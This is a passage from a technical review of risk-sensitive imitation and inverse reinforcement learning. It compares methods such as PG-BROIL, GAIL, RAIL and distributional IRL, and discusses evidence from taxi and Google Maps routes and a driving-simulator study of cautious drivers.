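| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The Reacher task is the closest large-scale match to the problem of an unseen hazard. The demonstrations contained no evidence about the unknown region, so its sampled weights ranged from −1 to +1. Both the mean and the most likely weight happened to be positive, so the planners that used them entered the region often. PG-BROIL mostly avoided it and still spent slightly more time at the target than the mean-reward planner. Avoiding the region counts as correct in the scoring, but if the region had been valuable, the same policy would have seemed too cautious.

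TrashBot is weaker evidence about risk. The mean reward gave the white area and trash roughly equal positive weights. Trash appears only in the white area, so a perfect planner for that reward would stay there and collect as much trash as possible. The mean-reward policy collected only 1.6 pieces, which suggests training got stuck on the easy reward for staying in the white area. Some of the sampled rewards gave that area a negative weight, so PG-BROIL discouraged standing still there. This may have helped training as much as it reduced risk.

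PG-BROIL reliably collects more trash than GAIL, but its advantage in avoiding grey depends on the run. An appendix reports that PG-BROIL, after the same amount of training, collected 9.2 pieces of trash and spent 2.0 steps in grey. GAIL, with 82 times as much training, collected 3.3 pieces and spent 0.35 steps in grey.

The last task is the video game Boxing, where the true reward is the game score, hits landed minus hits taken. Given three ranked pairs of mediocre play, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. The mean and most likely rewards put a high weight on landing hits and did not account for the risk of standing close to the opponent.

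For TrashBot and Boxing, the experimenters reported the $\lambda$ that worked best, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose $\lambda$ that way. None of the tasks with demonstrations has a reported CVaR, so their results show better behaviour under one intended reward rather than a better tail across the posterior.

### Matching visits against an opponent

GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, starts from a game. An opponent picks a cost for each state and action, and the learner picks a policy:

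$$\min_\pi\max_c\ \big(C(\pi) - C(\pi_E)\big) - H(\pi)$$

Here $C(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost along a path when the opponent has picked the cost function $c$, and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy. If the cost is a weighted sum of features with no limit on the weights, the opponent can make the cost gap between learner and demonstrator arbitrarily large whenever any of their feature counts differ. The learner must therefore match every count, and it picks the highest-entropy policy that does so, which gives the causal form of maximum entropy IRL.

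GAIL replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state-action pair came from the learner:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - H(\pi)$$

The expectations are totals along a path. The learner is trained to minimize its expected total of $\log D$, so it does well by visiting pairs that look like the demonstrator's. A discriminator no better than guessing gives every pair a probability of ½. At that point the learner visits each state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does, and their expected returns are equal under any reward that depends on the state and action. An exact match also fixes the action probabilities in every state the demonstrator visits, so the entropy term affects those probabilities only when the match is inexact.

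A learner can match a demonstrator's average state visits exactly and still get very low returns more often. For example, consider a corridor with two successive forks. At each fork the agent passes through either a red cell or a white one, and the two branches then rejoin. The demonstrator crosses exactly one red cell per trip, at the first fork on half its trips and at the second on the rest. A learner whose choices depend only on its current state can match these visits only by choosing each branch with probability one half. It then crosses no red cells on a quarter of its trips and two on another quarter. If each red cell gives a reward of −10, both agents average −10 per trip, but the learner gets −20 on a quarter of its trips, while the demonstrator always gets −10.

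### Heavier tails than the expert's

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) looked for this kind of difference by comparing GAIL with its expert on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The experts were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on each task's true reward, and GAIL learned from between 18 and 240 expert runs, depending on the task. In histograms of 250 runs each for the one-legged Hopper and the Humanoid, GAIL had heavier tails of bad runs than the expert.

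Their remedy adds the CVaR of a run's total cost to GAIL's objective. The true reward isn't available in training, so the costs come from the discriminator. They chose a weight for the CVaR term between 0.25 and 0.75 for each task after a coarse search. The table shows the average return over the worst tenth of runs, converted from their costs and measured with the true reward.

| CVaR at 0.9 | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
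|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL had a worse tail than the expert on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, Walker, its tail was better than the expert's, so imitation doesn't always make the tail worse. RAIL had a better tail than GAIL on all five tasks.

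Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst tenth is five runs. The Humanoid expert scored about 9,840 or more on nine runs in ten, and a single early fall could lower its CVaR by nearly 2,000. Santara and colleagues did not tabulate average returns alongside the tail results, so some of GAIL's bad runs may reflect poor imitation overall rather than a wider spread around the expert's average. The results date from 2017, when GAIL was the leading method on these benchmarks.

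RAIL guards against outcome risk under the discriminator's single cost function. In the tests of PG-BROIL, this helped little when the reward itself was uncertain. RAIL spent less time in the grey region than GAIL in TrashBot but collected half as much trash, and the two performed nearly the same in the Reacher task.

### Matching the whole distribution of returns

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, call standard imitation learning "inherently risk-neutral" because it matches only average returns. They also object to RAIL, since the average and one CVaR describe only a small part of the expert's attitude to risk. Their learner minimises the Wasserstein distance between its own distribution of returns and the expert's, which is the smallest average shift in returns needed to turn one distribution into the other. In the corridor, the returns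 on a quarter of the learner's trips would have to move from −20 to −10 and those on another quarter from 0 to −10, so the distance is 5.

If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the average returns differ by at most $\epsilon$, and the CVaRs over the worst fraction $q$ of runs differ by at most $\epsilon/q$. The second bound is loose for rare disasters. For example, it guarantees that the averages over the worst 5% of runs differ by at most 1 only if the distance is at most 0.05.

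The coin-tossing learner needs a memory to reduce its distance. Lazzati and Metelli let the policy depend on the reward collected so far as well as the current state and time step. In the corridor, the agent then takes the white cell at the second fork if it has already lost 10, and the red one otherwise. They prove that a policy of this kind can always match the expert's return distribution exactly, even if the expert's choices depend on its whole history. To keep the memory small, they round each reward to a multiple of $\theta$, which adds an error of at most $H\theta$ over $H$ steps.

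They give two algorithms, RS-BC and RS-KT. RS-BC copies the expert's action frequencies for each combination of state, time and reward so far. RS-KT uses known transition probabilities and a linear program to find the policy whose returns best match the observed ones. For a given accuracy and confidence, the number of demonstrations that RS-KT needs is proportional to $H^2/\epsilon^2$, regardless of the number of states or actions, whereas the bound for RS-BC grows with both.

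The algorithms were tested on 50 random worlds, each with two states, two actions and five steps, and with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The experts' choices depended on their history.

| Wasserstein distance from the expert | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD (matches visits) | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

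The two standard methods stop improving because no policy without memory can match these experts. When the experts' actions depended only on the current state and time, behaviour cloning was slightly better than RS-BC at every sample size. Coarse rounding also made RS-KT less accurate. At $\theta = 0.5$, its distance stayed above 0.1 even with 10,000 demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli did not report CVaR, but the distances bound how far each method's CVaR can be from the expert's. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound for CVaR over the worst 5% is about 0.1 for RS-BC and about 1.4 for behaviour cloning.

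The main limitation is that both algorithms need to know the reward, which maximum entropy IRL sets out to find. Assuming a known reward removes the risk that comes from uncertainty about it, rather than addressing that risk. For an unknown reward, Lazzati and Metelli seek a policy that matches the expert's return distribution under every possible reward. They prove that, when the transitions are known, a number of demonstrations proportional to $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ is enough, ignoring logarithms, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. But the proof relies on an idealised solver, for which they have no practical algorithm. Even a perfect match would only reproduce the expert's attitude to risk, including any recklessness.

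### Rewards that are themselves random

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) treat the reward as unknown and let it vary from one visit to the next. Each state-action pair has a distribution of rewards, such as a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, and they try to learn these distributions from a fixed set of demonstrations.

In the game that underlies maximum entropy IRL, the reward should make the expert's average return at least as high as the learner's. Wu and colleagues require more. One return distribution first-order dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold. If $F^{-1}(v)$ is the return at rank $v$, running from the worst at 0 to the best at 1, the amount by which the expert fails to dominate the learner is

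$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\ F_\pi^{-1}(v) - F_E^{-1}(v)\big)\,dv$$

In the corridor, the averages are equal, so mean matching makes no further correction. But the learner's best quarter of trips beats the expert's by 10, so the violation of dominance is 2.5. The reward model is trained to reduce this violation while staying close to a prior distribution.

The policy then maximises entropy plus a risk measure that the designer picks in advance, usually CVaR with a risk parameter of 0.05. Using a single measure is an approximation, because recovering Wu and colleagues' original objective exactly would require considering every measure in a broad family. The designer's choice also sets the attitude to risk, and Wu and colleagues leave learning it from the demonstrations to future work.

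Wu and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of their reward objective falls below $\epsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. This guarantees only that the method gets near a stationary point, which need not be the best solution. Maximum entropy IRL with linear rewards has a stronger property, since its likelihood has no inferior local maxima. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, and Gaussian rewards are unbounded. Wu and colleagues do not claim to recover a unique reward.

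One simulated task uses a small grid with two goals, where the reward at one goal varies with a mean and variance of 1. A risk-averse agent went to the more reliable goal on nine trips out of ten. From these ten trips, the method identified both goals and the high variance at one of them, while a Bayesian IRL baseline missed the variance. But a risk-neutral agent with maximum entropy randomness would make the same choices if the uncertain goal were worth about 2.2 less. The data fit both explanations, and the method infers high variance because it assumes the agent is risk-averse.

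It is also unclear what the learned spread means. Wu and colleagues derive their distribution as an approximate posterior, which would represent uncertainty about the reward (a source of reward risk), but then compare it with the actual variation in rewards (a source of outcome risk).

In a test on animal behaviour, rewards were inferred from 159 sequences of mouse movements and compared with dopamine recordings. The inferred mean rewards correlated with mean dopamine levels at about 0.3. A skewed reward distribution fitted the recordings better than a symmetric one.

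The control experiments used simulated robots with occasional penalties. HalfCheetah, for example, incurs a penalty of 70 with probability 0.1 on each step that it runs above a speed limit. The experts maximised CVaR, and each method learned from ten demonstrations.

| Average return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
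| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |

Wu and colleagues class the last two methods as maximum entropy IRL. The gap is less decisive than it looks because Offline ML-IRL relied on a transition model that came from risk-neutral behaviour and didn't suit the new experts. With ordinary rewards, Offline ML-IRL scored 11,231 on HalfCheetah, compared with 7,779 for distributional IRL, but it used additional data. With equal data, distributional IRL scored 11,239.

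A comparison of six variants on HalfCheetah better isolates the effect of the objective. On a scale where the worst variant scores 0 and the best scores 1, the full method scored 1.00, and replacing only its dominance objective with mean matching reduced this to 0.22. This is good evidence that matching averages loses useful information about a risk-averse expert. However, the main comparisons on these robots report average returns, and the closest thing to a measurement of the tail is a plot of return distributions for HalfCheetah.

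### Reconstructing a language model's reward

Engineers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. An auditor who can use the finished model but not its reward model can try to infer the reward with IRL.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, treat each prompt as a single decision. They generate one answer from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model, and assume that the second is better. Their maximum entropy version gives the fine-tuned answer $o^+$ a probability of

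$$\frac{e^{R(o^+)/\tau}}{e^{R(o^+)/\tau} + e^{R(o^-)/\tau}}$$

where $o^-$ is the original model's answer and the temperature $\tau$ controls how decisively reward differences affect the choice. This is the path form with only two paths. The reward $R$ is a function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

The usual ambiguity about the reward remains. If $R$ is linear, the pairs provide no evidence about its weight on any direction in which the embeddings of the two answers never differ, just as a floor without blue cells provides no evidence about the reward for blue.

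Patel and colleagues focus on "failures", pairs of answers where the learned reward scores the wrong answer higher or scores the two almost equally. If labels are available, they also include answers whose toxicity the reward scores incorrectly. They train a second reward component only on these failures, under a stricter rule. In the maximum entropy version, a lower temperature or a larger weight makes each failure count for more. Training starts with the clearest errors, then moves to subtler ones while reducing the emphasis on failures.

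They also prove that stricter constraints on failures shrink the set of acceptable rewards, and conclude that this reduces ambiguity. But for linear rewards with a required margin, a smaller set of rewards doesn't necessarily leave fewer possible rankings of answers. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin, so a reward that satisfies the ordinary margins can be rescaled to meet stricter ones without changing its ranking. The constraints narrow the possible rankings only if something else limits the size of the weights. The smaller set may also exclude the true reward. If two answers are almost equally good, forcing a wide gap between them is a mistake, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can wrongly treat such ties as errors.

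The tests used language models that had been fine-tuned to be less toxic. The models had 135 to 410 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. The results below are for the largest model. AUC measures how well the inferred reward separates good answers from bad ones, and STARC measures how far that reward is from the true one after removing differences of scale and offset.

| Maximum entropy version | AUC (higher is better) | STARC (lower is better) |
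|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures from toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures from small margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Without labels, the method became the best classifier, but its learned reward moved further from the true reward, possibly because the fine-tuned answer isn't always the better one. A reward marked as failing on such a pair may be right, and in that case extra training would make it worse. (The paper's text says this version has the lowest STARC error, but its table contradicts this.)

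Patel and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to fine-tune a model again. The failure-aware reward reduced the rate of toxic answers to about 6%, compared with about 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. This is a useful average gain, but the rate counts a mild insult and a violent threat equally, and the experiments include no measure of the worst answers, such as CVaR. On a separate test of 10,000 comments, the improvement was smallest for threats, the rarest of four kinds of toxicity. The failure-aware reward got 31 threats right that the standard reward got wrong, and the reverse was true for 24.

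## What data on human choices show

Researchers know a simulated expert's true reward and attitude to risk, but they don't know a person's. With human data, they therefore usually test a model by measuring how well it predicts choices they held back from training.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a road network with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at junctions), then split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

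The reward had 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. All drivers and destinations shared one set of weights. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from only its start and end.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
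| Action-by-action, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a margin. The action-by-action model suffers from label bias. Maximum entropy IRL matched about one percentage point more of the route distance than its best rival, and Ziebart and colleagues report that its advantage was statistically significant on every measure. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say it correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the share of distance matched. Only 53% of trips matched for at least 90% of their length.

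The difference in log-probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, a typical trip is about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy IRL as under the action-by-action model. Some of this difference may come from the limited class of paths that Ziebart and colleagues used for fitting, because a model that divides its probability among fewer paths gives each of them more.

None of these scores is evidence about bad outcomes. The road network was deterministic, so no driver in the model faced a gamble. The scores also describe typical trips, so a predicted route that shares 95% of its length with the driver's counts as a success, even if the remaining 5% goes through an underpass that the driver avoided because it floods. The predicted route was the single most likely path, which is the path an ordinary planner would choose with the same weights. The test therefore supports the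 fitted weights but doesn't check the random policy or its guarantee of equal expected return.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, 2008) used the same taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip in progress. Ziebart and colleagues later reported that adding the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion raised the share of route distance matched to 82.6%. Models that predicted each turn from the destination or from the last few road segments matched about 62%. But a driver who already knows about an accident faces a known delay, so even these data do not show how drivers treat delays they can't foresee.

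The same group also tried the method on diaries from 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. Encoding a person's day as a sequence of 18 kinds of activity took an average of 118.3 bits with their model, 122.6 with a simple Markov model, and 1,200.9 with uniform guessing, which is what 288 five-minute slots would take. The small gain over the Markov model is hard to attribute to maximum entropy, because only the maximum entropy model used age, gender and the time of day.

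### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to a road graph with 200 million states. They used 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes from people who had navigation switched on. Their main measure counted a prediction as correct only if the whole route matched. The baseline was the estimated travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

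| Exact route matches | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine metro areas | Two-wheelers, metro areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | not run | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Receding horizon inverse planning | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report relative gains of 15.9% over the baseline for driving (about 7 percentage points) and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds (about 11 percentage points). They describe both gains as global, although they had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

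Barnes and colleagues' method, receding horizon inverse planning, makes random choices for a fixed number of steps and then follows the best path to the destination. With an unlimited number of random steps it becomes maximum entropy IRL, and with one step it becomes the action-by-action model. Ten steps gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all the nearby options but only approximate the rest of the journey. The accuracy results are weak evidence for this, since the best version beat its closest rivals by only about 0.2 percentage points and the threshold for statistical significance was a lenient p-value of 0.122.

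The form of the reward mattered much more than the choice of IRL method. For driving, maximum entropy IRL matched 45.2% of routes with a linear reward and 49.2% when every road segment had its own adjustable reward. In Nottingham, the adjustable rewards corrected an error in the map data, which marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. People kept driving through, so the learned reward cancelled the penalty on that road.

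"Route quality" here means agreement with the routes people took. People using navigation normally see a suggested route, so some of that agreement may reflect earlier advice from the app. The road model was again deterministic, and the researchers again removed trips with loops, poor GPS or unusual length. About half of the predicted routes didn't exactly match the routes taken, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish a harmless alternative street from a dangerous road.

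### Modelling a cautious person

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) allows the demonstrator to be risk-averse. It extends work that Majumdar, Singh and colleagues presented earlier that year. Both papers assume that people evaluate uncertain outcomes with a coherent risk measure.

A coherent risk measure reduces an uncertain return to a single number and satisfies four conditions. If one plan does at least as well as another whatever happens, it gets at least as high a value. Adding a sure amount to the return raises the value by that amount. Doubling every return doubles the value. Holding two gambles together is worth at least the sum of their separate values, so the measure never penalizes diversification. The average and CVaR both satisfy these conditions.

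Every such measure is a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. If outcome $i$ gives a return of $x_i$, then

$$\rho(X) = \min_{q\in\mathcal{E}}\sum_i q_i\,x_i$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the envelope. (Singh and colleagues work with costs, so they take a maximum.) A risk-neutral person's envelope contains only the true distribution, and the envelope of someone who always prepares for the worst contains every distribution. For CVaR at level 0.8, it contains every distribution that multiplies no true probability by more than five.

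The envelope can also represent a dislike of unknown odds. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix whether the prize is for red or for black, although no single belief about the other urn makes both choices sensible. If a person's envelope contains every possible mix, the unknown urn has a worst-case value of zero for either colour, which explains both choices.

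The learner infers the envelope by starting with every distribution and removing those that the demonstrator's choices rule out. Suppose a driver can hang back for a sure return of −3, or follow closely for a return of −1 if the car ahead keeps going and −11 if it brakes. If the driver follows closely, no distribution in the envelope can give braking a probability above 0.2, because at 0.2 the expected return from following closely is −1 − 10 × 0.2 = −3, the same as from hanging back. For single decisions with known costs, Singh and colleagues prove that this procedure eventually predicts the demonstrator's choices exactly.

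When the costs are unknown too, they estimate the costs and the envelope together by maximum likelihood. Their model changes one part of the soft Bellman equations, replacing the plain average over chance outcomes with the worst average in the envelope:

$$Q(s,a) = \min_{q\in\mathcal{E}}\sum_i q_i\big(r_i(s,a) + V(s'_i)\big)$$

Here $s'_i$ is the next state if outcome $i$ occurs, and $V$ is its soft value. If the envelope contains only the true distribution, the model reduces to the causal form.

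### Ten people behind an erratic driver

Singh and colleagues tested the model on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them.

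The risk-neutral model used the same features and planning horizon as the risk-sensitive one but averaged over the true probabilities. Each model predicted how the gap between the cars would change in 51 test segments. The table shows how much lower the risk-sensitive model's average prediction error was.

| Participant | Error in gap | Error in relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| No. 2, followed at about six car lengths | 22.0% | 23.1% |
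| No. 5, often braked early | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| No. 4, followed at about three car lengths | 2.6% | −0.3% |
| Average of all ten | 10.6% | 11.4% |

The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, and the improvement was largest for those who drove cautiously. It also did better at a dangerous moment, when participant 2 was less than four car lengths behind and sudden braking could cause a crash. The risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model spread its probability widely and gave more weight to moves that would have closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model's worst errors for this driver came at five or six car lengths, where little was at stake.

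One weakness of the comparison is that only the risk-sensitive model could represent someone with mistaken beliefs about the leading car. A risk-neutral driver who wrongly expected it to brake 60% of the time would also keep well back, but the comparison model assumed that everyone knew the true figure of 30%. In Participant 2's inferred envelope, the probability of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, which excludes the true value of 0.3. The envelope for CVaR always includes the true distribution, so this driver may have been cautious, mistaken or both. A risk-neutral model with one fitted set of probabilities would have been a fairer comparison.

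Situations in which braking helps could distinguish between these explanations. When the follower has fallen far behind, braking by the leader closes the gap. A driver who believes that braking has a probability of 0.85 will rely on it, while a driver with participant 2's envelope will plan for the unfavourable end of the range and use 0.5.

A minute of driving contains few informative moments. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that one participant's inferred envelope in an earlier driving game covered almost every possible distribution, so the data had ruled out very little. Many choices are also redundant. If a driver has already shown that they assign braking a probability of at most 0.2, another choice with the same stakes adds nothing.

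Chen and colleagues therefore let the learner influence which disturbances the person faces. For each possible disturbance, such as braking or changing lanes, the learner simulates the choices that might follow and works out which part of the envelope they would test. It then favours disturbances that it expects to test unexplored parts. In one example with three disturbances, it chose them with probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17, and the next choice cut away a region that ordinary sampling had still not explored 40 steps later. They report faster and less variable convergence. On a real road, however, a robot car would have to brake in front of people to learn how averse they are to that risk.

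### How caution turns into dislike

If a model cannot represent caution, fitting it may attribute cautious choices to something else. Suppose a commuter can choose between an inland road, which always takes 14 minutes, and a bridge route, which takes 10 minutes nine times in ten but 40 minutes when the bridge lifts for a ship. The bridge route averages 13 minutes.

The commuter knows these odds and judges each route by its average time over the worst half of trips. That average is 16 minutes for the bridge, 2 minutes longer than for the inland road, so the commuter prefers the inland road. With a reward of −1 per minute and the usual maximum entropy randomness, the commuter takes the inland road 88% of the time.

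A commuter avoids the bridge route even though its average time, 13 minutes, is shorter than the alternative's. A risk-neutral learner whose features are average minutes and "uses a bridge" can match these choices perfectly by inferring that the commuter dislikes bridges as much as 3 extra minutes of travel. The bridge route then counts as 13 + 3 = 16 minutes.

The mistake also shows up on other roads. If the city builds a bridge that never lifts and always takes 12 minutes, the commuter would use it, but a planner using the learned reward counts it as 15 minutes and takes the inland route. If a road over a railway crossing has the same delays as the old bridge, the commuter would avoid it, but the planner counts it as 13 minutes and takes it.

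Singh and colleagues' fitted costs show a similar pattern for participant 5. The weight on getting dangerously close to the leading car was 0.19 in the risk-neutral model and 0.07 in the risk-sensitive model, while the weight on falling behind was 0.23 and 0.64, respectively. The risk-neutral model thus explained the driver's early braking as a preference for distance. For participant 2, however, the risk-neutral model put less weight on getting too close, 0.05 instead of 0.09, and predicted the driver's behavior less accurately. A risk-neutral model can't always account for caution as a stronger dislike of danger, because sometimes the available features can't reproduce the cautious behavior.

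### Telling preferences, beliefs and caution apart

Economists have studied the same inference problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust explain that the standard economic model leads to the same soft Bellman equations as the causal form, although it explains randomness differently. At each decision, a person has a private reason for or against each option and picks the best option. The analyst can't see these reasons, so the choices look random. If the strengths of these reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the causal form.

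The difference matters when a machine copies the behaviour. A driver may make a detour on one trip in ten because the tank is nearly empty. A random policy can match how often the driver detours, but it will make most of its detours when the car doesn't need fuel.

Economists usually want to predict how people will respond to a new tax or price, so they worry about which explanations of behavior they can tell apart using the data. With nine states and four actions, knowing a person's policy still leaves nine numbers in the reward undetermined. If the person's beliefs about where actions lead are also unknown, another 288 numbers are undetermined.

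The commuter's choices fit at least four explanations. Each row of the table shows how many minutes an option would seem to take.

| Explanation | Old bridge | New bridge, always 12 minutes | Old bridge, after learning its true odds | Road that always takes 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes bridges | 16 | 15 | 16 | 40 |
| Believes the bridge lifts one time in five | 16 | 12 | 13 | 40 |
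| Judges by the worst half of trips | 16 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Finds 40 minutes as bad as 70 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 70 |

Choices about the old bridge alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but choices in the other three columns can. Offering a safe bridge tests for a dislike of bridges, giving accurate odds tests for a mistaken belief, and offering a long trip whose length is certain tests for a special dislike of long trips. Someone who shows none of these and still avoids the old bridge is cautious about chance itself. Ordinary route data rarely contain all of these comparisons.

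When the comparisons are missing, researchers rely on assumptions. The most common is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and so rules out the mistaken belief in the table. Rawat and Rust warn that methods that learn directly from observed transitions, without modelling the probabilities, make this assumption implicitly.

Even with correct beliefs and a known discount factor, the analyst needs more information about the reward. One solution is an anchor action, an option in each state whose immediate reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which the anchor was to stop reading, with an assumed reward of zero. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit every observed choice perfectly and still mispredict what people do when conditions change.

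When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer beliefs from choices. In professional tennis, they assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves. Tennis suits this method because a game has only two results. Anyone who prefers winning should choose the serve with the best chance of winning, however cautious they are about known odds, so their caution can't be mistaken for a belief about their chances.

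The models that Rawat and Rust review assume that people maximise expected reward, so they cannot separately represent the caution of a traveller who judges an option by the worst half of trips. That caution appears as a preference if the analyst fixes the traveller's beliefs, or as a pessimistic belief if the analyst fixes the preferences. To separate caution from both, the analyst needs known odds, some options with certain results, and enough variation in the probabilities.

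Some predictions remain reliable despite these problems, because they are the same under every reward that fits the data. Rawat and Rust also cite field experiments in which a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Such a test is more informative than checking the model against ordinary trips left out of the fitting, because the treatment changes the conditions under which people choose.

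### Copying caution and being cautious

Risk-sensitive IRL learns how a person treats outcome risk, but it doesn't protect the learner against reward risk, because it still produces only one set of cost weights and one envelope. On the nine-cell grid, the result of each move is certain, so every distribution in an envelope gives the same return. A learner at the top right would choose between the red shortcut and the white detour based on its fitted weight for red, no matter how cautious the demonstrator was about chance.

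A method that copies people's attitudes to risk also copies their recklessness, not just their caution. A car that predicts other drivers should expect a tailgater to keep tailgating, but a car that drives the tailgater's family probably shouldn't tailgate. BROIL has the opposite strengths, since it guards against the risk of inferring the wrong reward but not against the risk of unlucky outcomes.

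A designer could combine the two by keeping several explanations of the demonstrator, each with its own reward and attitude to chance. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the commuter disliking bridges and to the commuter judging routes by their worst half. The new bridge then counts as 15 minutes under the first explanation and 12 under the second, compared with 14 for the inland road. A learner that averages the two gets 13.5 and takes the bridge, while one that uses the longer time gets 15 and stays inland. The railway crossing counts as 13 or 16 minutes, so both learners avoid it, whereas the planner that assumed only a dislike of bridges chose it.
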